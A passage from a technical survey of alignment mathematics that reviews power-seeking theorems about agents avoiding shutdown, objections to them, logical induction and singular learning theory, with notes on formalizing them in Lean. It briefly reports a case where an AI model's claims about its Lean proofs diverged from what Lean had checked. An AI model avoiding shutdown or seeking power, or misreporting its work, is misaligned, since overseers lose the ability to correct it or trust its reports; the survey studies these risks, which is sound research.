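To see why, suppose that A contains an optimal option under R and B doesn't. If we swap the rewards the same way as the states, the copy of A's best option in B earns what the original earned before. A's own options earn what their copies in B earned before, which was less than A's best option earned. The remaining options visit none of the swapped states, so their values stay the same. B now contains an optimal option and A doesn't. As before, the swap never sends two reward functions to the same one, so at least as many members of the orbit favour B as favour A.

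The theorem fails without the condition on the remaining options. Suppose an agent can stay in state a forever, or enter a room with two states, b and c. It can stay in b, but whenever it visits c it has to return to b on the next step. Staying in a and staying in b each use a single state, so comparing them meets the first condition. The rewards 4, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in 6 ways. Staying in a is optimal in 3 of them and staying in b in only 2. In the remaining one, with 4 on c and 3 on b, alternating between b and c is best. Alternating shares state b with staying in b, so the condition on the remaining options isn't met and the theorem doesn't apply. It does apply if B contains both of the room's options, and the count is then 3 to 3.

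The paper also states that the reverse relation fails when B contains an undominated option that isn't a copy of anything in A. In that case, B has a strict majority in at least one orbit, but it can't have one in every orbit because equal rewards always produce ties.

A corollary covers shutdown. If an agent can end up in at least two different states and stay there, then for most reward functions, in the same sense, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in any particular one of them. The corollary isn't specific to shutdown. In the four-outcome example, each of the three alternatives is also suboptimal in 18 of the 24 assignments. But the agent can't leave shutdown, so it must avoid shutdown entirely to end up elsewhere, whereas it can pass through other states on the way. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions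 on the game's states favour not being eaten by a ghost immediately.

The same kind of count shows that a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. But the two results together don't imply that optimal agents usually move towards states with more POWER. In a counterexample from the 2021 paper, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast to one with POWER 2/3, yet going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3 because the northern route is often a detour.

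Turner's 2019 paper claims in its introduction to prove that an action's chance of being optimal is likely to be proportional to the power it supplies, but one of its figures shows an exception. The 2021 version states this exception as a proposition, which is the clearest correction between versions. The 2021 version also drops the assumptions that the environment is deterministic and that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

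### Agents that don't act optimally

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli in 2022, removes the assumption of optimal behaviour. It applies to any procedure whose probabilities of producing an outcome in a set A or a set B depend on a parameter θ, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there are n permutations such that, whenever θ makes A more likely than B, applying any of them to θ makes B more likely than A. Different permutations must also never produce the same new parameter, even when applied to different values of θ that make A more likely.

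By the theorem, every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A, so B is at least as likely as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in each orbit. In the shutdown example, the reward for shutdown can be swapped with any of three others, so n = 3 and the guaranteed fraction is 3/4, which is exactly 18 out of 24. With 500 alternatives to shutdown, the guaranteed fraction would be 99.8 percent.

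The words "at least as likely" are needed because of ties. If three of the four outcomes have reward 1 and the other has reward 0, the orbit has four members. Staying on is strictly better only in the member where shutdown has reward 0. In the other three, shutting down is just as good.

Many decision rules are retargetable in this sense, provided that the permutations also map the full set of options to itself. The paper's list includes maximizing expected utility, choosing at random among options above a threshold, taking the best of k random draws, and quantilizing with a uniform base distribution. The result doesn't cover quantilizers whose base distribution gives shutdown a high probability, which is what a designer would choose to make a quantilizer accept shutdown.

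Minimizing utility is on the list too, since the lowest of the four rewards is also on shutdown in only 6 of 24 assignments. An agent that ignores its rewards and picks one of the four outcomes at random stays on three times out of four. So we can infer very little about an agent's motives or competence from the theorem. When one set of outcomes is larger than another, treating all outcomes alike is enough to produce a tendency toward the larger set.

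The paper's claims about trained agents are less precise. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards the designers give for collecting items, so changing those rewards can't retarget it to other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect a better explorer, Go-Explore, to be retargetable. They illustrate this with an agent that can get a key in the first room and a sword further on. They argue that the agent stays in the first room only if the key's reward is larger, and that swapping the two rewards then makes it leave. But the agent can also collect both items. If both have positive value, collecting both is better than collecting only the key, so an optimal agent would leave the first room whichever reward is larger.

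They also conjecture that if a sequence of procedures converges to one with this tendency, the procedures themselves have it from some step T onwards, under "rather mild conditions". The conjecture can't be formalized until someone supplies these conditions, which would at least have to deal with ties, because a procedure indifferent between A and B can be the limit of procedures that all slightly prefer A. The conjecture also requires one T that works for every parameter, whereas the kind of convergence it assumes allows a different T for each.

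### What a Lean version would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formalization of a power-seeking theorem. The closest Lean project seems to be *RL Theory in Lean*, which represents finite Markov chains as matrices and takes limits of averages to prove that they have stationary distributions. A formal version of Turner and colleagues' theorem would need similar limits.

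The counting step itself needs no theory of decision processes. With the declaration of the type Θ left out, it could look like this:

```
theorem at_least_as_many (orbit : Finset Θ) (φ : Θ ≃ Θ)
    (f g : Θ → ℝ)
    (stays : ∀ θ ∈ orbit, φ θ ∈ orbit)
    (flips : ∀ θ ∈ orbit, f θ < g θ → g (φ θ) < f (φ θ)) :
    (orbit.filter fun θ => f θ < g θ).card ≤
    (orbit.filter fun θ => g θ < f θ).card
```

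`Finset Θ` is a finite set of parameters, and `Θ ≃ Θ` is a map with an inverse. The hypothesis `stays` means that φ maps the orbit into itself, and `flips` means that φ reverses every comparison that favours g. The conclusion compares the sizes (`card`) of two subsets of the orbit. The proof should take only a few lines, because Mathlib already has permutations, orbits and the fact that no one-to-one map exists from a larger finite set to a smaller one.

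The proof of the corresponding lemma in the 2021 paper has a small, harmless slip. It uses an unnecessary condition to rule out collisions, namely that the permutation isn't in the stabilizer, the set of permutations that leave something unchanged. No permutation causes collisions, because every permutation has an inverse. A Lean proof would leave the remark out.

Connecting this lemma to an agent takes more work. For each policy, the visit distribution adds up the discounted time that the agent spends in each state:

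f(γ) = e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …,

where eₜ lists the probabilities of being in each state after t steps. The entries of f(γ) add up to 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)f(γ) gives shares of time. The options in Theorem 6.13 are the limits of these shares as γ approaches 1, and a formal proof has to show that the limits exist. Turner and colleagues prove that each entry of f(γ) is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. A ratio of polynomials that stays between 0 and 1 near a point has a limit there, which settles the question. Nothing in this argument seems to be beyond Mathlib.

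POWER requires more care at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The paper's results cover both values, and it defines POWER there by limits. The printed formula contains the factor (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0 at γ = 1. At γ = 0 the factor divides by zero, which Lean evaluates as 0. A direct translation would therefore give every state a POWER of 0 at both values. The kernel would accept a proof that states with more options have at least as much POWER there, but the theorem would be trivial.

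| Claim | Grade | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 theorem on average reward and its corollary on shutdown | Ready to check | Write the definitions and the limits |
| More options give at least as much POWER for most reward functions | Ready to check | Define POWER by limits at γ = 0 and γ = 1 |
| The 2022 theorem and the fraction n/(n + 1) | Ready to check | Count ties as agreement |
| Procedures that converge to a retargetable one eventually share its tendency | Underspecified | State the conditions and decide whether T may depend on θ |
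| Better training methods are more retargetable | Informal | Define "better" and a class of training methods |
| Optimal agents accumulate resources at other agents' expense | Informal | Put other agents and resources into the model |

### Later theorems

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár published a follow-up in 2023 that replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with one about training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, they assume that a trained agent acquires some goal consistent with its training, and then reason about the set of such goals. This is closer to how developers build AI systems, but no theorem shows that training produces an agent with a goal in that set. *The Veto Variable* also describes POWERplay, a 2022 set of tools for measuring these incentives in simulated environments, including some with several agents.

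Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers the earlier theorems too narrow. They assume that an agent's goal is a discounted sum of separate rewards, and some make detailed assumptions about the environment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, for example, divide the world into regions and fix the rules by which resources in one step produce resources in the next. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, with any utility function over the final outcomes. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals as a random utility function, whose distribution must treat all outcomes alike and give some probability to every region of possible utilities.

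In this setting Tarsney defines several kinds of power and proves that each is a convergent goal, though to different degrees. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, which limits how useful convergence is for prediction.

Orbits have the same limitation. For example, an agent might have to choose between getting outcome a for certain and an even chance of b or c. If one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, the gamble is better in two of the three assignments. If two outcomes are worth 1 and the other 0, a is better in two of the three. Neither option is ≥ₘₒₛₜ the other, so if we know nothing about the agent's goals, we have no reason to predict either choice. Tarsney argues that predictions are more reliable for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. His definitions use only finite trees and ordinary probability, so existing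 libraries should be able to express them.

### Objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the 2021 theorem and doesn't dispute its hypotheses, but denies that it supports the alignment claim people draw from it. The argument for catastrophic risk needs agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful for most of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And since POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals, an agent that wants to save whales can seek it too.

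Turner and colleagues largely concede the point. They conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Tarsney defends only the premise that power is a convergent goal, and leaves open how hard it would be to train away the tendency to seek it.

Thorstad next objects that the same theorem can be made to favour shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has five final outcomes and staying on has three, the highest of eight different rewards falls in Dreamland in five eighths of all assignments, so most assignments favour what is in effect shutdown. If this changes what agents do, the danger is easy to remove. If it doesn't, because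 a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

Thorstad's objection is to the assumption that a model's division of the world into states reflects what an agent could care about. A partial reply is that if an agent that stays on can still enter Dreamland later, staying on keeps all of Dreamland's outcomes available as well as its own, so an agent that maximizes average reward never does better by entering immediately. But Thorstad's main point still holds, because splitting one state into several equivalent ones can change which option has the majority without changing anything in the world.

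His last objection is that the permutations aren't equally likely. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives another member of the same orbit, but nobody would conclude that he prefers helping her only by chance. Adding more crimes as options would increase the number of permutations in which he prefers crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. He describes the theorem as counting involutions, which only swap pairs. It actually counts all permutations, but the objection works either way.

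This is the strongest of the three objections. Counting 18 of 24 assignments gives a probability of 3/4 only if all 24 are equally likely, which the theorem doesn't assume. If training puts the highest reward on shutdown nine times out of ten, the agent will shut down nine times out of ten, and the theorem will still be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and note elsewhere that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, which may be right but can't be shown by counting permutations.

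Applying the theorems to trained systems also requires an account of what reward does in training. In May 2023, Turner added a note to his earlier post on these results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He says the post presents a very unrealistic picture of reward, because a reward function shapes a network during training and doesn't necessarily become the network's goal. He describes the 2022 paper as more realistic in its treatment of reward functions, which in that paper can be just inputs to a training procedure. But to use that theorem, someone would have to show that permuting the rewards in a real training run redirects the trained system in the required way, and Turner and Tadepalli present this as speculation.

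## Logical induction: a precise criterion and a long list of consequences

The agents in the power-seeking theorems know the best policy for any reward function as soon as they receive it. A real agent would have to work it out, and would be uncertain about a question of pure mathematics until it finished. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. Anyone who follows the rules perfectly must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

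*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces these rules with a weaker requirement. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money at limited risk. The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this requirement and that many other properties of good reasoning follow from it.

### The criterion

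The definition has four parts:

- A deductive process is a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on, which a program can list. For example, Dₙ could be every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters.
- A market gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.
- A trader produces a strategy each day, which is a list of sentences and the number of shares of each to buy or sell. These numbers can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously.
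- A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. A trader's plausible net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares in such a world.

A trader exploits the market if the trader's plausible net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound over all days and all plausible worlds. The logical induction criterion covers only traders whose strategy for day n can be written out in time polynomial in n. A market meets the criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader exploits it.

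Valuing shares in plausible worlds lets a trader profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of φ at $0.20 and 10 shares of ψ at $0.30, for $5 in total. If the deductive process later lists "φ or ψ", then in every plausible world at least one set of shares pays $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

A trader's trades must vary continuously with prices because some sentences refer to the market's own prices. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A trader that buys one share below 0.5 and sells one otherwise would profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must make no trade at some price in between.

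### A price that never settles

Suppose the price of a sentence keeps moving between $0.40 and $0.60. A trader can repeatedly buy one share at $0.40 and sell it at $0.60, gaining $0.20 per cycle. Its net worth never falls below −$0.40, its value after the first purchase if the sentence is false. After 1,000 cycles it has $200 in every world. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't keep moving this way.

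In the formal version, the trader's strategy must be continuous, so it buys a full share at 0.40, nothing at 0.45, and a proportional fraction in between, and it sells in the same way between 0.55 and 0.60. The paper's trader also keeps track of what it owns so that it never holds more than one share. If it instead bought 10 shares before the first sale, 100 before the next, and then 1,000, every batch would make a profit, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market. The same argument works for any two levels that a price keeps crossing, so every price in a logical inductor converges.

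### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

The algorithm starts with a method for defeating one trader. If the trader bets on a single sentence, it buys T(v) shares at price v, where a negative T(v) means it sells. If T(0) ≤ 0, the algorithm sets the price to 0, because selling shares for nothing can't make money. If T(1) ≥ 0, it sets the price to 1, because a share is never worth more than that. Otherwise the trader buys at 0 and sells at 1, and the algorithm chooses a price in between at which the trader does neither, which exists because T is continuous.

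When there are several sentences, the number of shares T(φ) that the trader buys of a sentence φ may depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that adds T(φ) to the price of each sentence φ and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unchanged. At the unchanged prices, the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it can't gain in any world.

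The fixed point may involve irrational prices, which a program can't write down exactly, so the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in every world. By continuity, rational prices close enough to the fixed point meet this condition. The trader's total gain is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

To defeat all traders at once, the algorithm combines them into one "trading firm". It gives each trader a budget of b dollars before adding up their trades, because otherwise one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's gains. If a trader with a budget of $1 is already down $0.40 in some plausible world, and its next trade could lose another $1.20 there, the algorithm halves the trade. Once the original trader would have lost its whole budget in some plausible world, the budgeted version stops trading. A trader that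 exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a large enough budget leaves its trades unchanged.

Nobody knows in advance which budget is large enough, so the firm includes every trader with every budget, and gives trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. It can lose at most the sum of b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2. If any trader could exploit the market, its share of the firm's profits would grow without limit while the others lost at most $2, so the firm would exploit the market too. But each day's prices are chosen so that the firm's total gain never exceeds $1, which means no trader on the list exploits the market.

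These figures also imply that trader k with budget b can never be worth more than 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If the trader that buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.6 is number 100 on the list and has a budget of $1, its limit is about $8 × 10³⁰. The price could therefore swing about 4 × 10³¹ times before it had to settle. There is no bound on the date of the last swing, because any amount of time can pass between swings.

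The theorem covers every deductive process, but the printed construction doesn't define what happens once a process lists a contradiction. No plausible worlds remain at that point, so the budgeting formula takes a minimum over an empty set. The theorem is still true, because a trader then has plausible net worths on only finitely many days, and these can't grow without limit. A Lean proof would have to treat this case separately or use Mathlib's convention that the infimum of an empty set of real numbers is 0, which would make the trader stop trading.

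### What follows from the criterion

Most of the consequences have the same kind of proof: if the market lacked some property, a particular trader could exploit it.

**Coherence in the limit** means that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The prices of provable sentences go to 1, those of refutable sentences go to 0, and if φ and ψ provably can't both be true, the price of "φ or ψ" approaches the sum of their prices. If a provable sentence stayed at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then gain $0.10 a day by buying one share each day.

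A sentence that can't be refuted keeps a limiting price above 0. Otherwise a trader could buy one share at $1/2 or less, another at $1/4 or less, another at $1/8 or less, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total, but its net worth would have no upper limit in a plausible world where the sentence is true. Likewise, a sentence that can't be proved keeps a limiting price below 1. The price of "PA is consistent" therefore never approaches 1 in a logical inductor over PA, although the price of "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most n symbols" does as n grows. This is partly unavoidable because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every general statement whose instances all hold.

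**Provability induction.** Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability that a logical inductor assigns to φₙ on day n, approaches 1. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. For each input n, running the program proves that its output is one of these three. For large n, a logical inductor assigns this statement a probability near 1 by day n, even if running the program would take until day 2ⁿ. This is its main advantage over a method that waits for proofs.

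**Calibration.** Among sentences that can each be proved or refuted and whose price is near 0.8 on the day in question, the fraction that are true approaches about 0.8 if it converges. If it doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning close to 0.8. The fraction can fail to converge when, for example, sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all sentences in a cluster are true or false together, depending on a digit of π that is very hard to compute. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence, but at least 90 percent of all sentences so far are true right after a true cluster, and at most 10 percent are true right after a false one.

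A related theorem is the source of the common claim that a logical inductor gives "this distant digit of π is a 7" a probability of 10 percent. The theorem is precise, but applying it to π requires assuming that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence of digits in which 7 appears more or less than 10 percent of the time.

**Self-trust.** Löb's theorem limits how far a theory can prove its own proofs trustworthy. Logical inductors have a weaker, probabilistic form of trust in their future prices. Let f(n) be a day later than n, and let Iₙ be a continuous version of "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is above p". It is 0 up to p and rises to 1 just above p. Write Eₙ for the expected value according to prices on day n. Then

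Eₙ[φₙ · Iₙ] ≥ p · Eₙ[Iₙ] − (an error that tends to 0).

Roughly, if a sentence's price will be above p later, its probability should be at least p now. Taken literally, this fails when φₙ is the sentence "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so its probability given that price is 0. The theorem avoids this problem because Iₙ is continuous and can't separate 0.5 from prices just below it.

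The error term also limits the theorem, which guarantees self-trust only for future opinions that stay reasonably likely. If the chance that the later price is above p shrinks towards zero, so do both sides of the inequality, and the theorem no longer constrains the conditional probability.

### Where polynomial time enters the proofs

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Lean version of the 2016 paper. Polynomial time looks like the main obstacle, since proof libraries have so little on it, but much of the paper doesn't need it. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that their method works for other classes of traders. In fact, the existence proof works for any countable list:

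```
def Exploits (T : Trader) (P : Market)
    (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) : Prop :=
  BddBelow (worths T P D) ∧ ¬ BddAbove (worths T P D)

theorem exists_market (T : ℕ → Trader)
    (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) (hD : Monotone D) :
    ∃ P : Market, ∀ k, ¬ Exploits (T k) P D
```

`worths T P D` is the set of plausible net worths, and `BddBelow` and `BddAbove` mean that a set has a lower or upper bound. `Monotone D` means that the deductive process never withdraws a sentence. The theorem states that for any list of traders, there is one market that none of them can exploit. If `∃ P` and `∀ k` changed places, the market could be different for each trader, and the proof would need only the fixed-point step.

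This version doesn't need rational prices, because the market can use the exact fixed point. Isabelle's analysis library already has Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Sentences can be built from basic statements with "and", "or" and "not", because the definition of a plausible world doesn't depend on the rest of their meaning. Convergence and coherence in the limit also fit this framework, since each needs only a countable collection of explicit traders, which the list can include.

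But the version above no longer guarantees that a program can compute the prices. Without that guarantee, the theorems about learning are much less interesting, because an uncomputable market could price every theorem at 1 from the first day. Computability is easier to add than a time limit, since one can state it directly in Mathlib as a property of a function. Proving it for this algorithm would be tedious because every step needs its own proof, but no theory seems to be missing.

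The paper's main theorem, that there is a computable market no polynomial-time trader can exploit, needs little complexity theory. The algorithm lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit, and replaces any program that exceeds its limit with one that does nothing. The proof only has to show that every polynomial-time trader is on the list, without proving that any particular program runs in polynomial time.

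The consequences do require such proofs, because deriving a contradiction from the criterion involves constructing a trader and showing that it runs in polynomial time. The choice of notation can affect whether it does. In the paper's proof of convergence, the formula for a trader's holdings on day n contains the previous day's holdings three times, so written out in full it would triple in length every day. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by letting strategies name intermediate results and reuse them, and a formal definition of a strategy would need the same feature.

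A sensible first step would be to prove the consequences for any class of traders that is closed under certain operations, such as adding two strategies or running a search for n steps. The proof that polynomial-time traders form such a class could come later. The paper's appendix is a better starting point than the separate proofs in the main text, because many of the appendix's results depend on a single lemma. The lemma concerns an efficiently generated sequence of traders, each guaranteed to gain at least a fixed fraction of the number of shares it trades. If the numbers of shares traded can be computed efficiently from the market's prices, they must shrink to zero.

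Self-trust needs more because its sentences describe the market's own prices, so the theory must be able to express the algorithm in arithmetic. *Foundation*, the Lean library with Gödel's theorems, would be the natural place to start.

| Result | Grade | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| For any countable list of traders, some market defeats them all | Ready to check | Write the definitions and apply Brouwer's theorem |
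| Convergence and coherence in the limit, if the list includes the traders used in the proofs | Ready to check | Write out those traders |
| A computable market defeats every polynomial-time trader | Ready to check | Prove that every step of the algorithm is computable |
| Provability induction and calibration for all polynomial-time sequences | Waiting on libraries | Build tools for proving that traders run in polynomial time |
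| Self-trust | Waiting on libraries | The same tools, and a description of the market in arithmetic |

The paper proofs look sound apart from small slips. For example, the proof about unpredictable sequences contains the claim that a sum "must instead be bounded", but the argument just before it shows that the sum is infinite, and the next step requires it to be infinite.

Some newer work on logical induction does use Lean. *What comes with cheap math?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes new results that its author developed mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote the Lean proofs. The author had not read the proofs or even the formal statements, and instead asked the model whether the statements matched the English claims. These conversations had already exposed several large gaps between what the model claimed and what Lean had checked. Until someone reads the statements, it is hard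 to know which results the proofs establish.

### No deadlines and no decisions

None of these theorems gives a day by which a logical inductor's prices will be good. For provable sentences in general, no computable deadline can exist. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable sentence and every ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε. One could then decide whether a sentence is provable by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a price that is at or below 1 − ε after the computed day, for some ε. The first search succeeds if the sentence is provable. Otherwise, the sentence's limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are provable in a theory like PA.

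Deadlines could still exist for particular kinds of sentences, but the existing proofs suggest that they would be very late. The trader behind provability induction limits its risk by holding at most one share of unsettled sentences. Suppose theorem n takes until day 2ⁿ to prove. If the trader buys theorem 10 on day 10, it makes no profit until day 1,024. If it then buys theorem 1,024, its next profit comes after about 10³⁰⁸ days. Other traders may do better, but no theorem shows by how much.

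The algorithm is also far too slow to use. If the firm trades in 20 sentences and the search considers only prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ combinations to try. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices, and they say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They suggest that a simplified version, with a limited set of fast traders and approximate prices, might work well in some narrow area, but they leave this to experiment.

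The theory's claimed value for alignment is that it will help people build AI systems whose reasoning they can rely on. "Logical Induction" expresses the hope that designers will be able to relate practical shortcuts to an ideal method that is known to behave well, as they already do with Bayesian inference. This is plausible as a research strategy, but no theorem connects the criterion to a trained network. It would be difficult even to test whether a system meets the criterion, because no finite record of its probabilities can show that it passes or fails. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could give every sentence a probability of 1 for the first trillion days.

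The criterion also covers only beliefs. An agent with harmful goals could use accurate probabilities as well as any other agent. To choose an action, a logical inductor would need a further rule, and evidential decision theory again has trouble with options of probability zero. Once the deductive process has proved that the agent won't choose an option, the probability of that choice goes to 0, and the theorems don't guarantee that probabilities conditional on it are reasonable.

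## Singular learning theory: a theorem that rests on resolution of singularities

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory. It covers many neural networks and other models much closer to real AI systems than logical inductors, which resemble no system in use. The theory's main theorem describes how such a model learns from n samples by Bayesian inference, and alignment researchers use it to study how networks change during training. The proof depends on resolution of singularities, a deep theorem in algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964.

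### One best parameter, with curvature in every direction

Suppose a model has a list w of d parameters and gives each data point x a probability p(x|w). Its average loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(x|w) over the true distribution of the data. Classical statistics assumes that L has a single minimum point w₀ and curves upwards in every direction from it.

This makes the loss nearly quadratic around w₀, so n samples narrow each parameter to a range of width about 1/√n. The region that fits the data well then has a volume proportional to n^(−d/2), whose negative logarithm is (d/2) log n. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard way to choose between models, adds this penalty to the total loss. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, part of an introductory series on the theory, gives an example in which polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and 15 are fitted to noisy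 points from a quadratic. Their BIC scores are 63.1, 62.8, 64.8 and 87.2, so the quadratic has the lowest and therefore best score.

Neural networks break the assumption. Take a network with one hidden unit and output abx, where x is the input and a and b are weights. If the right output is always 0, every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect. These pairs form a cross, and the loss is flat along both arms and has no curvature in any direction at the centre. In a large network, the loss is also flat in the directions of a hidden unit's incoming weights whenever its outgoing weights are zero, because the incoming weights then have no effect. A model is called regular for a given true distribution if the classical assumption holds, and singular otherwise.

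### The free-energy formula

Bayesian inference starts with a prior φ(w), a distribution over parameters, and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The free energy is

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) dw.

It is low when a large region of parameters fits the data well. Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss. The theorem states that the average free energy over all samples of size n is

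E[Fₙ] = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) is an error that stays bounded as n grows. The learning coefficient λ and its multiplicity m measure how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks. For small ε, the prior probability that K(w) ≤ ε is roughly a constant times ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty. If the prior is positive at a best parameter where some direction has no curvature, λ is below d/2.

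Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, lists these hypotheses:

- The samples are independent and come from the same distribution.
- The parameters lie in a closed, bounded set W, and the prior is smooth and vanishes near the edge of W.
- L is real analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, and the support of the prior contains a minimizer w₀.
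- Let f(x, w) = log(p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)), whose average over x is K(w). For some c > 0, the average of f is at least c times the average of f² for every w.

The last condition keeps noise in the data from swamping the excess loss. It fails, for example, if the true coin is fair and the model's two best parameters set the probability of heads to 0.3 and 0.7. The two are equally good on average, but after a million tosses their total losses typically differ by about 850, which is far larger than λ log n.

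Someone who copied this summary into Lean would run into three problems. The first is in the printed formula, which begins with nK(w₀) + nS, where S is the entropy of the true distribution. K(w₀) is zero by definition, so only nS remains, which is right only if the model can match the true distribution exactly. In general, nL(w₀) should replace both terms.

The condition on the prior is also too weak, because a smooth prior can vanish extremely fast at w₀ and still have w₀ in its support. If K(w) = w² and the prior is proportional to exp(−1/w²) near zero, the free energy grows like 2√n. At a million samples that is about 2,000, while the formula gives about 7. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Shaowei Lin, 2010) avoids this by requiring the prior to be an analytic function times a positive smooth one.

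Finally, the formula can fail even when the average loss L(w) is analytic. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and let p(x|w) = 1 + w cos(2πNx), where N is a positive whole number that can change with w. L(w) doesn't depend on N, so it is analytic however N varies. But if N takes enough different values near w = 0, some of them will fit the noise in any sample, and the free energy will grow more slowly than the formula predicts. Watanabe rules this out in his longer treatments by assuming that f itself depends analytically on w.

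### Two networks with two weights each

The network with output abx has excess loss a²b² if its input x has variance 1 and the output noise has variance 1/2. A network with two independent inputs and output ax₁ + bx₂ has excess loss a² + b² under the same conditions. Both have two parameters, so the BIC penalizes them equally.

The loss a² has λ = 1/2. When losses that depend on separate parameters are added, their learning coefficients add, so a² + b² has λ = 1 and m = 1. When such losses are multiplied, the product has the smaller of their coefficients. The coefficients of a² and b² are equal, so a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

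At a million samples, log n is about 13.8 and log log n about 2.6, so the complexity terms are 13.8 for a² + b² and 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 for a²b². With a uniform prior on the square where a and b run from 0 to 1, and with the noise in the data left out, the exact values are 14.1 and 5.0. The bounded error is 0.2 for a² + b² and 0.7 for a²b².

The difference comes from volume. The points in the square where a² + b² is at most one millionth form a quarter-disc with an area of about 0.0000008. The points where a²b² is that small lie along both axes and cover an area of about 0.008, roughly 10,000 times as much.

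### How the proof works

Leave out the noise at first, so that the integral to estimate is ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw. This is easy if K is a monomial, a product of powers of the variables. In one variable, substituting t = nu²ᵏ shows that

∫₀¹ exp(−nu²ᵏ) uʰ du ≈ C n^(−(h+1)/(2k)).

With several variables, the smallest of the exponents (h + 1)/(2k) determines how fast the integral shrinks, and each additional variable with that same exponent contributes a factor of log n.

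Hironaka's theorem says that a change of variables w = g(u) can always bring K into this form. The new variables live on a manifold, a space that looks flat up close, and finitely many coordinate charts are enough. In each chart,

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

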